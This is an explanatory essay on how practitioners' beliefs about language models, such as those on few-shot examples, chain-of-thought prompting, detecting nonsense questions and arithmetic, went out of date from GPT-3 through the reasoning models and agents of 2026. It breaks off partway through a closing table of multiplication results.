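# How practitioners' beliefs about language models go out of date

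## What practitioners believe about models, and how such beliefs fail

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and writes text in reply. People who build with these models develop rules about which tasks a model tends to get wrong and how to word a prompt so that it gets them right. Quite a few of these rules were correct for the model people learned them on but wrong for a later one.

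The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called including worked examples in a prompt one of the top tips he gives people. He said this in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work at the AI company Anthropic on Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's Claude models write and run software for a user. Shihipar had just told him that models of roughly the Claude Opus 4 generation, from 2025, did better with a lot of examples, but that removing the examples helped with the newest models, because they came up with better ideas than the examples contained. Shihipar said that this had surprised him too.

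The tip had good evidence behind it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-3 answered 64.3% of trivia questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% when the prompt also held solved questions. Across many tasks, this gap widened as models grew larger. A careful reader in 2020 could fairly have expected examples to matter more with each better model, but the opposite happened for Claude Code.

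A *practitioner intuition* is a working belief about a model's limits or proper handling, formed by using or building with models rather than derived from theory. It usually isn't tied to a date, a named model or an agreed test, so it is easy to keep holding after it stops being true. A theorem is safer because it follows from stated premises, and no new model can refute it. A benchmark score records how one named model did on one fixed test, so it remains true of that model after better ones arrive. A forecast specifies a date and an outcome, so anyone can see when it is wrong. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes a contest from summer 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted how well models would score on two tasks in each of the next four years. By summer 2022, the actual results had passed the consensus forecast for 2024.

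People rely on intuition partly because theory covers little of what they need to know. Bowman explains that developers can predict quite precisely how well a future model will guess the next word of a text, which is one broad measure of the model. OpenAI forecast a measure of that kind for GPT-4 from small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources. Developers can't predict as well which particular tasks a new model will manage. A model may fail consistently at a task, and one trained the same way at five or ten times the scale may do it well. Until someone tests the new model on a task, experience with the previous model is often the best guide available.

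### Generations of models, and the vocabulary of prompting

A model generation is a group of models that share a training approach and a level of ability. Four generations matter for the history of these beliefs.

| Generation | Date and examples | What a user typically supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 2020: GPT-3 | The opening of a text whose natural continuation was the answer, often with examples |
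| Instruction-tuned models | 2022: InstructGPT, ChatGPT | A plain request, with examples or a call for step-by-step work on harder tasks |
| Reasoning models | From September 2024: OpenAI's o1 | A short, direct request |
| Agents | In use in late 2026: Claude Code, tools built on OpenAI's GPT-6 family | A goal and its background, for work that runs over many steps |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of ordinary text, most of it from the internet. Such a model is called a *base model*, and it continues a request as if it were the start of a document. Fortune (2022) gave the example that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well write another request, to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Users learned to type something like "The translation of 'cat' in French is" instead and let the model finish the sentence.

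Brown and colleagues named the main prompting options. In *zero-shot* prompting, the user gives only an instruction. In *few-shot* prompting, the user adds solved examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, which was as many as its input could hold. Prompting with a single example is called *one-shot*. Reading the examples doesn't change the model, so the next prompt has to include them again. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the user asks the model to write out its steps before it answers, for instance with the words "Let's think step by step". Nobody designed GPT-3 to do this, and according to Bowman, the ability was discovered several months after the model's broad release.

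*Instruction tuning* came next. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as a reward to train GPT-3 to give answers that people would rate highly. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to that of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was a hundred times smaller and GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Much of the advice written for GPT-3 was no longer needed. ChatGPT followed later in 2022. Its trainers used nearly the same method but also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). Developers had also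 started to train models on program code alongside its plain-language comments. In *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) thought this mattered more than the human ratings because it tied words to something outside the text.

With o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI turned chain-of-thought from a prompting technique into something the model did without being asked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) taught the model to work through a problem in writing, correct its mistakes and switch approach when one was not working. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think on each question. Models of this kind are called *reasoning models*.

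The step to the agents of late 2026 is harder to date. An *agent* is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can open files, run commands and respond to the results. That software is called the *harness*. Part of the change came from the harness and part from training, and developers disclose less about training than they did in 2022. Wu told Willison that Anthropic is aiming for ever longer tasks and teaches Claude to make good assumptions when a request is vague. Reasoning is now built in, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has no setting to turn it off. Wu remembered reading every permission request from the first Claude Code, in early 2025, and often refusing. By mid-2026 her team could delegate many features in a single prompt.

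Agents depend heavily on the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before every user request. A mistaken belief does more damage there than in a single question because it affects every user. Wu's team went back through Claude Code's system prompt and found statements that were true about 90% of the time and gave the model a wrong instruction the rest of the time.

### Four ways a belief goes out of date

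Sometimes a supposed limit disappears. In January 2023 Goldberg wrote that language models were badly equipped for numbers and mathematics, and that he suspected "they will not get very far" without more explicit modelling. Twenty months later OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. The company's earlier GPT-4o had solved 12%. Goldberg's prediction allowed for progress through more explicit modelling, and OpenAI did change the training. But his complaint was about how models represent numbers, and OpenAI credits the gain to training in written reasoning.

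A technique can also become unnecessary. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for developers who use o1 and its successors, says that these models do not need to be told to think step by step because they already do. A user who keeps adding the instruction often loses nothing by it, and so has little reason to find out that it is no longer needed.

A technique can also go from helpful to harmful. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) had several models write 195 Python functions, with and without an instruction to explain the answer step by step. With the instruction, the average number of correct functions rose from about 68 to 74 for Mistral-7B, a small model, but fell from about 79 to 76 for the later Mistral-Large. The drop is small, although it appeared in all three runs. Mistral-Large is also many times bigger than Mistral-7B,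 so the reversal may be due to size as much as to generation.

It is easy to confuse unnecessary instructions with harmful ones. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the team deleted over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This is good evidence that those models no longer needed the deleted text, but not that the text did harm, since one would expect removing harmful text to improve the results. For harm, the team relies on what its members saw in use, such as transcripts in which Claude received one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another forbidding comments. The older models still get the full prompt, so the old rules may still be good for anyone who uses those models. Advice can also reverse direction. The Decoder relays Shihipar's account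 that prompts began short and full of examples, grew longer as models improved, and have now shrunk again.

Finally, practitioners can be wrong about how models will progress. Some time between 2014 and 2017, a panel asked Goldberg what he would do with unlimited computing power, and he replied that he would train a really huge language model "just to show that it doesn't solve everything". By 2023 he judged that ChatGPT had solved all the language-understanding problems he had been thinking of. He called himself only "sort of" wrong, because instruction tuning and training on code had made ChatGPT more than the pure language model he had meant. Such expectations are about models that do not exist yet, so practitioners cannot test them as they could test a claim about an existing model.

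### When the prompt was at fault

Some beliefs about models don't go out of date, because they were never true. Bowman points out that a model will often fail at a task as first asked and then do it correctly after a slight rewording. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the model could claim not to know an answer when a question was phrased one way and answer correctly when it was phrased another way. In such cases the model had the ability but the first prompt failed to bring it out, so a user who concluded that the model could not do the task was already wrong before any newer model came out.

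A practitioner can tell a prompt's failure from a model's by keeping the model fixed and changing the wording. If the same model then succeeds, the prompt was the problem. If every sensible wording fails and a later model succeeds on the same task, the problem was probably the earlier model, and the belief that models couldn't do the task was correct until they improved. Chain-of-thought prompting is the main historical example of fixing a prompt's failure. Adding "think step by step" could get a model to solve whole categories of math and reasoning problems that it otherwise got wrong, without retraining.

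One prompt that works reliably shows that a model can do a task, but no number of failed prompts proves that a better one does not exist. Bowman therefore puts much more trust in positive results on well-designed tests than in negative ones. He does not attribute every failure to the prompt, however, since researchers who tried in good faith to get the best out of the models of the time still found what looked like systematic weaknesses, for example in handling negation. A single success also proves little, because the model may have memorised that example from its training data.

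Instruction tuning is hard to place on either side of this distinction. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to reach through prompts, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much that was new. If so, someone who said in 2021 that GPT-3 could not reliably follow a plain request was right about how the product behaved but wrong about the abilities it contained. The difference hardly mattered to a developer choosing a tool at the time, but it matters a good deal to anyone predicting what the next model will do, because a little more training may be enough to bring out an ability that is present but hard to reach. It also matters for estimates of how long beliefs last, since anyone who ignores it will credit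 new models with abilities the old ones already had.

### The kinds of evidence

Dated written advice shows what somebody recommended and when, but not whether it worked. Retesting a later model on a task that an earlier one failed can mislead if the later model met the published task during training. Controlled prompting experiments isolate a single change of wording, but the effects are often smaller than the variation between laboratories' results. When Rudyk and colleagues reran part of an earlier study with GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks, their scores averaged 6.5 percentage points lower, while the prompting styles they shared with that study differed from one another by less than three points. Rewritten prompts and software show which beliefs developers acted on, but a developer may delete text to save money or to tidy up, and even Wu said that her team is not completely confident that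 any given change to a system prompt improves the product. Records of people changing their minds depend on memory, and Shihipar, who once approved Claude Code's actions one at a time, told Willison that he no longer even remembers doing it.

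## Advice written for GPT-3, and what instruction tuning changed

Most of the early advice on prompting GPT-3 is in blog posts and on Twitter (now X). Reynolds and McDonell noted in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) that developers using OpenAI's API and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had mostly shared their techniques on blogs and Twitter.

These posts can reasonably be treated as case reports. A good one gives the grounds for a belief, often with the exact prompt, but it can't show how many other people held that belief. The writers were also an unusual group. For most of this period, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the list started with OpenAI employees. Their InstructGPT paper contains one clue about ordinary users. The team had to ask contractors to invent plain requests for the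 first round of training, because customers didn't often send such requests to GPT-3.

### Writing the beginning of a document

Because a base model only continues text, a bare request could easily fail to get an answer. OpenAI published GPT-3's output for the moon landing request, which was four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This continuation makes sense if the document is a list of exercises, and nothing in the prompt ruled that out.

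The user could instead format the request as a transcript, with "Q:" before it and "A:" on the next line. An answer usually follows "A:" in such transcripts, so a base model will usually attempt one. But the format gives little indication of how long or simple the answer should be, and after answering, the model tends to write itself a new question.

In a few-shot prompt, the user first writes two or three finished explanations, say of rain and of gravity, each under its own request. The moon landing request comes last, with nothing beneath it. The examples show the length and tone as well as the task, and a base model will mostly follow the pattern, though it sometimes copies content from the examples too.

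Reynolds and McDonell explained that an ambiguous prompt gave erratic results because GPT-3's outputs were spread over all the ways that anyone might continue it, whereas a single person would continue it in one way. They advised writing prompts that fit the wanted continuation but not the unwanted ones.

The same reasoning applied to quality. In July 2020 Arram Sabeti, an early user, had GPT-3 write stories under the same made-up title and author, changing only the line above them. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* reports that stories introduced as "award winning" had more polished sentences, while those introduced as coming from fanfiction.net had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Sabeti compared only about five stories per opening and knew which was which, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Still, it is what one would expect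 from a model trained to continue text in the same style, whether the writing is good or bad.

### Gwern's rule

Reynolds and McDonell considered the online writer Gwern's work the most comprehensive survey of what GPT-3 could do. On 17 July 2020 he posted a reminder to other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model produce an output, which involves some chance, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. He added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked in the end. Five days later he compared using a half-working prompt to teaching a trick to a superintelligent cat, which could do it but often wouldn't.

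His advice was to imagine that a person had already written the desired text, and to type its first few sentences. When GPT-3 kept drifting from literary parody into book reviews, he wrote the opening of the parody himself and let GPT-3 continue. Longer prompts were not always better. When he wanted an imitation of one well-known person, including a full title or an Amazon summary produced generic praise, so he had to shorten the prompt. He also recommended low randomness for questions with one right answer and high randomness for fiction. Before blaming the model, he checked whether the prompt was poor, the sample unlucky or the input too short to hold what the model needed. He also considered whether the fault came from GPT-3 receiving text in chunks rather than letters.

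The rule was a useful check on the critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2020) reported major problems in every kind of reasoning they tested. They had no access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. They pointed out that such a small sample might have missed more serious problems, but it might equally have missed better prompts.

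Someone who always blames the prompt will never have to accept that a model has a limit. Gwern didn't always blame the prompt. He tried to teach GPT-3 to tell whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They stayed almost equal however many examples he added. If the examples had been helping at all, the probabilities should have moved a little, so this is much better evidence of a limit than a run of wrong answers.

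His post of 17 July got about 100,000 views, a large audience for technical advice about a product in closed testing, though the view count does not measure how many readers agreed.

### The nonsense questions

The best-documented argument over a GPT-3 prompt began that same month, when the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). He used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering, a transcript of five ordinary questions with correct answers. GPT-3 answered many ordinary questions well, but answered absurd ones just as readily. It replied that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to reply that a question was nonsense or that it didn't know the answer. He also warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically, and that his included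 no nonsense questions.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon wrote such a prompt. He added an introduction about "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense. Every question in Lacker's transcript had received a straight answer, so another straight answer was the natural continuation, but Cammarata's introduction made an objection natural too.

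Sabeti tested the idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), using more examples and no randomness. GPT-3 correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of its mistakes on sensible questions involved things it could not have known, such as the password to a stranger's email account.

These totals slightly overstate how well GPT-3 did. It at first rejected a question about how a hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, asked again and counted the second result. He also reworked some of his nonsense examples into eight sensible questions, which are not among the 36. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Sabeti reported all of this and concluded that GPT-3 was fitting its answers too closely to his examples.

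The argument resumed in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published similar absurd exchanges in The Economist as evidence of GPT-3's "hollowness". A user called rictic replied on the forum LessWrong with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022). rictic told the model to answer nonsense with "yo be real", and on the first and only attempt it reliably separated Hofstadter and Bender's questions from sensible ones.

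Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating common questions from unusual ones, so he changed the prompt to allow three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He also added three examples, then asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there were as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It gave a real answer only seven times, and five were right. Davis judged that it did better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was "certainly not reliable", and noted that his sample was very small.

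Readers of rictic's post ran their own versions. One asked about President Harding's great-grandparents, and the model called the question nonsense. Another asked much the same questions using a setting that generates twenty answers and keeps the most probable. The model now replied that no record existed for most of the obscure questions, but it failed an easy one it had got right before, about whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla.

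A third commenter's objection seems to me the most important. People seldom ask nonsense questions, so a model needs strong evidence before it treats a question as nonsense. If the prompt states that there will be nonsense questions, the model needs less evidence, and crude cues, such as words that rarely occur together, may be enough.

I think both sides claimed too much. Lacker had correctly described GPT-3's behaviour under the standard prompt. The better prompts showed that it could often detect nonsense, but Davis's questions are good evidence that it couldn't do so reliably. The 2022 exchange isn't a clean retest of Lacker's test, because rictic used text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

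### Whether examples teach a task or identify it

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 did better with solved examples in its prompt, and a common interpretation was that it learned the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples often only helped it identify which task to do. They used translation from French as their example because nobody can learn French from ten sentences, so the model must already have the ability.

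They compared prompts on two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human's.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format used by Brown and colleagues | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
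| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence about a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the two labels alone did better than the original format with ten examples, and adding ten examples to the labels made almost no difference. Adding a single example made the result worse. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of a continuing story.

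The argument is broader than its evidence, which comes from one task, chosen because the model already knew it. On Babbage, the labels alone did slightly worse than ten examples in the original format. Brown and colleagues had also reported higher scores with 64 examples (36.4 and 38.3 for models of about these sizes), but API limits prevented Reynolds and McDonell from repeating that test. They still recommended examples for tasks that needed an unusual format.

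Still, if examples mostly identify the task, as their account held, a model that can identify it from a plain request should need fewer of them. Someone who believed that examples teach the task had no reason to expect this.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In the first stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. This stage alone made the model treat a request as an instruction to follow.

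For the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs and used them to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B is

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred get high probabilities.

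In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. The reward model only approximates what people like, so a model that pursued its score too hard could end up writing things that score well and read badly. The team therefore subtracted a penalty, and the quantity to be maximised was

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

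Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the first-stage model gives it. β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model being trained close to the first-stage model. This stage lowered the model's scores on some standard benchmarks, but the team reversed most of the drop by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

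Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt. Equally good answers would have given 50%, so skilled prompting closed only a fair part of the gap. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should draw only on the supplied text.

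Two of the researchers competed to write GPT-3's prompt, spending an hour each with the model, and the team used the reward model to pick the winner. A longer search might have found a better prompt. Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT, which could also have biased the comparison, but the results hardly changed when the team repeated it on prompts written for GPT-3.

OpenAI began offering early versions of InstructGPT in January 2021, about six months after Gwern's posts and a month before Reynolds and McDonell's paper. It made the models its default in January 2022.

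### What became of the old tricks

After instruction tuning, users no longer had to phrase a request as the beginning of a document. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in French, a language that hardly appeared in the instruction training. When asked for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three other story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference but did not select among the outputs. The old advice still applies to base models.

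Chat models still receive a kind of question-and-answer transcript, but the user doesn't have to type it because the software marks where each turn begins and ends. Examples in the prompt are now much less necessary for identifying the task, but they are still useful for showing an unusual format. Controlled experiments are needed to determine whether they help newer models in other ways.

Phrases such as "award winning" mattered less once models were trained on people's rankings, because the training favoured answers that people rate highly whether or not the prompt mentioned quality. Prompts that tell a model it is an expert are a later form of the masterful translator prompt. Users had also led GPT-3 through maths problems by writing a dialogue that took one step at a time, an early form of chain-of-thought prompting.

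Instruction tuning introduced new problems to work around. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such answers by telling the contractors to reward humility. The model also did worse when a request contained several constraints.

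Giving the model permission to object is the advice that has stayed useful longest. InstructGPT would still accept a false premise and explain why people eat socks after meditating. But when a prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it followed that instruction better than GPT-3 did, so the advice worked better after instruction tuning. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a commenter on rictic's post reported that it handled the disputed questions with no special prompt.

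Many models still fail on harder questions. Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, published results in 2026 for 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. GPT-4o clearly rejected 12% of them, the later GPT-5.4 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 91%. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help, and made several of them worse. Small models can do even worse, and Lacker's description of GPT-3 would be fairly accurate for one that runs on users' own devices. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that this model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise.

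## Arithmetic and letter counting, retested on later models

"Language models cannot do arithmetic" is an easy belief to test on each new model, because each sum has one right answer and a tester can always make up new sums. A particular pair of random 20-digit numbers is unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data, which removes one of the main worries about retests. Researchers stated a version of the belief in 2021, and as late as February 2026 *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) called the leading models "stubbornly bad" at basic arithmetic. Eight months later, three leading models multiplied 20-digit numbers without a mistake. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can either answer at once or work the answer out in writing first, and the results differ greatly depending on which of these a tester measures.

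### GPT-3's scores

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind. The model had no calculator and wrote only the answer. The scores below are taken from *A survey on GPT-3* (2022), which reproduces them.

| Task | Instruction only | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
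| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

It was unclear whether GPT-3 calculated these answers or remembered them. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly gave 99,999,999 for 12,345,678 + 87,654,321. It gave the same answer for 12,345,678 + 8,765,432, which is actually 21,111,110. The researchers guessed that GPT-3 could not calculate at all and was recalling sums from the internet.

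That guess went too far. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for just two ways of writing each problem, but memorization is still unlikely to explain scores of 80% on addition and 94% on subtraction. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which is a calculation error. It probably recalled the famous sum and calculated most of the others, though it did so badly once the numbers got long.

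### How a number reaches the model

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each piece with a code number. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a string of digits into groups of three from the left, and any one or two digits left over form a last, shorter token. The multiplication 1234 × 5678 = 7006652 therefore becomes:

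123 | 4 × 567 | 8 = 700 | 665 | 2

The token "123" stands for 1,230 here, but it would stand for 12,300 in the number 12345, so the model has to account for the number's length to interpret the token correctly. It also has to write the largest part of the answer first. The opening tokens alone give 1,230 × 5,670 = 6,974,100, which starts with 697. The correct answer starts with 700 because of the final 4 and 8. People who multiply on paper avoid this problem by starting from the right.

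GPT-3's tokenizer was less regular because it grouped digits by how often they appeared together in ordinary text. Early users found that adding commas to long numbers greatly improved its arithmetic. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, did well at four- and five-digit sums when trained on numbers split into single digits. GPT-3 mostly got these sums wrong. Multiplication remained hard even with the split digits.

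Bie and colleagues found a trace of the same problem in GPT-5. It added long numbers more accurately when their number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no short token at the end.

Still, tokenization makes arithmetic harder without making it impossible. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B in *Modular Arithmetic*. This base model has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and receives a number like 147 as a single token, but it scored 100% on simple addition and subtraction. Single-digit tokens don't guarantee success either. Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B receives every digit separately, yet it got only 0.8% of answers right in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) when multiplying three-digit by four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

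### Why written steps help

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), each of which works on the results of the one before. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many calculations can be done in sequence when each needs the result of the last. The number of layers is the same whether the model is computing 2 × 3 or a 20-digit product.

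Writing out the working gets around this because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. The next pass starts from the bottom layer with the earlier result already in the text. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of working has run through all its layers 1,000 times before it answers.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Show Your Work*, training models to write out long addition in what they called a *scratchpad* before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the model first adds 9 and 7, then writes a 6 and a carry of 1. On the next line it adds 2, 5 and the carry, and writes 8 with no carry. It then answers 86. Each line needs only one small sum, and the model can look back at the carry instead of holding it internally.

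The team trained models of up to a billion parameters on sums of one to eight digits. Without a scratchpad, even the largest failed to learn the task. With a scratchpad, models above a certain size learned it and also made progress on sums of nine and ten digits, which were longer than any in their training. These models had specialised training, but chain-of-thought prompting later got general models to produce similar steps.

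*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves that a transformer whose internal numbers have limited precision can compute in one pass only what a *constant-depth threshold circuit* can. Such a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and it has the same number of layers however long the input is. If the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold, these circuits cannot solve some problems that seem to need many steps in sequence, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), by the same researchers, shows that writing out intermediate steps raises this limit. A few steps add little, but if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, a suitable transformer can solve every problem that an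 ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The theorem does not rule out a transformer multiplying in one pass, because constant-depth threshold circuits can add and multiply whole numbers. A particular model may still have too few layers or parameters for long numbers, or may never learn the method in training.

There is good evidence that training is part of the problem. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes small transformers of 2 to 12 layers that researchers trained in the standard way to multiply four-digit numbers. All of them scored below 1% because they did not learn to store intermediate results for later use. The researchers then added one thing to the training, which taught a two-layer model to store those results. That model scored 99% without writing any steps, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful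 LLMs learn multiplication*. It could only multiply, so its score is weak evidence of what a general model will learn, but it does show that the architecture didn't make the failure inevitable.

### The argument that written steps would not be enough

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. The paper also argued that writing out the steps could not solve the problem.

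They had some evidence for this. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and separately on multiplications with every step written out. Either way, it became almost perfect at the sizes it had practised and failed at larger ones. The written steps were also unreliable. In multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the working, so the steps can't have produced those answers.

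Their theoretical argument is about how errors build up. Suppose that a calculation has n independent steps and that the model gets each one wrong with probability ε. The chance that it gets every step right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which approaches zero as n grows. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers on paper takes 400 single-digit multiplications, even before the additions. If the model gets one in 100 of them wrong, it will get all 400 right about 2% of the time. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, it will succeed about 96% of the time.

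So for any fixed error rate per step, the model must start to fail at some length, but we can't tell from the argument which length. Lowering the error rate can make that length much greater. The argument also assumes that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to notice its mistakes and correct them. Dziri and colleagues were careful to accept that transformers can in principle express multiplication, and they said that their budget had kept them from training further. But they also made the much stronger claim that step-by-step solutions could not resolve the difficulty.

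The first reasoning models could multiply longer numbers than earlier models could, but they still struggled above a certain length. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, tested multiplication with numbers of different lengths and found that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while o1 struggled only beyond nine digits. In the university's *Q&A with the Experts*, which AIhub reprinted as *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Deng explained this as a failure to generalise. He said that a model trained on numbers of up to nine digits typically can't multiply ten-digit numbers, whereas a student who has learned to multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten.

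Dalton (2025), in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, similarly concluded from tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasoning models cannot apply a procedure to data of arbitrary length. The model's accuracy dropped abruptly once the numbers passed a certain length, and beyond that it wrote less working than it had for easier problems. However, allowing the model more reasoning moved the drop to longer numbers. The results therefore show a limit for one model at each setting, which is weaker evidence about reasoning models in general.

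### The retests of 2025 and 2026

*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, uses seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025 no model solved the last one. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven, five times each. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In 2025 the test's software rounded the correct answer to the last problem, so it may have marked a right answer as wrong, and the tester did not rerun the older models. The problems had also been public for a year, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

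Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, made a more informative comparison, between models that reasoned at length and models that reasoned little or not at all, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models with little or no reasoning did very badly at multiplication, and results improved only when a model could write a great deal of working first. On the harder kinds of calculation, models wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single answer. The researchers told the models not to use a calculator but could not check whether commercial models complied, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

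The newest results are from 31 October 2026. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten models newly generated problems, 20 at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon answered every multiplication problem correctly, up to 20 digits by 20 digits. The table lists these results beside the earlier ones.

| Model and year | Digits | Exact answers | Working before the answer | Tools | Source |
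|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 2 × 2 | 29.2% | None | None | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 3 × 3 | 59% | None required | None | Dziri and colleagues |
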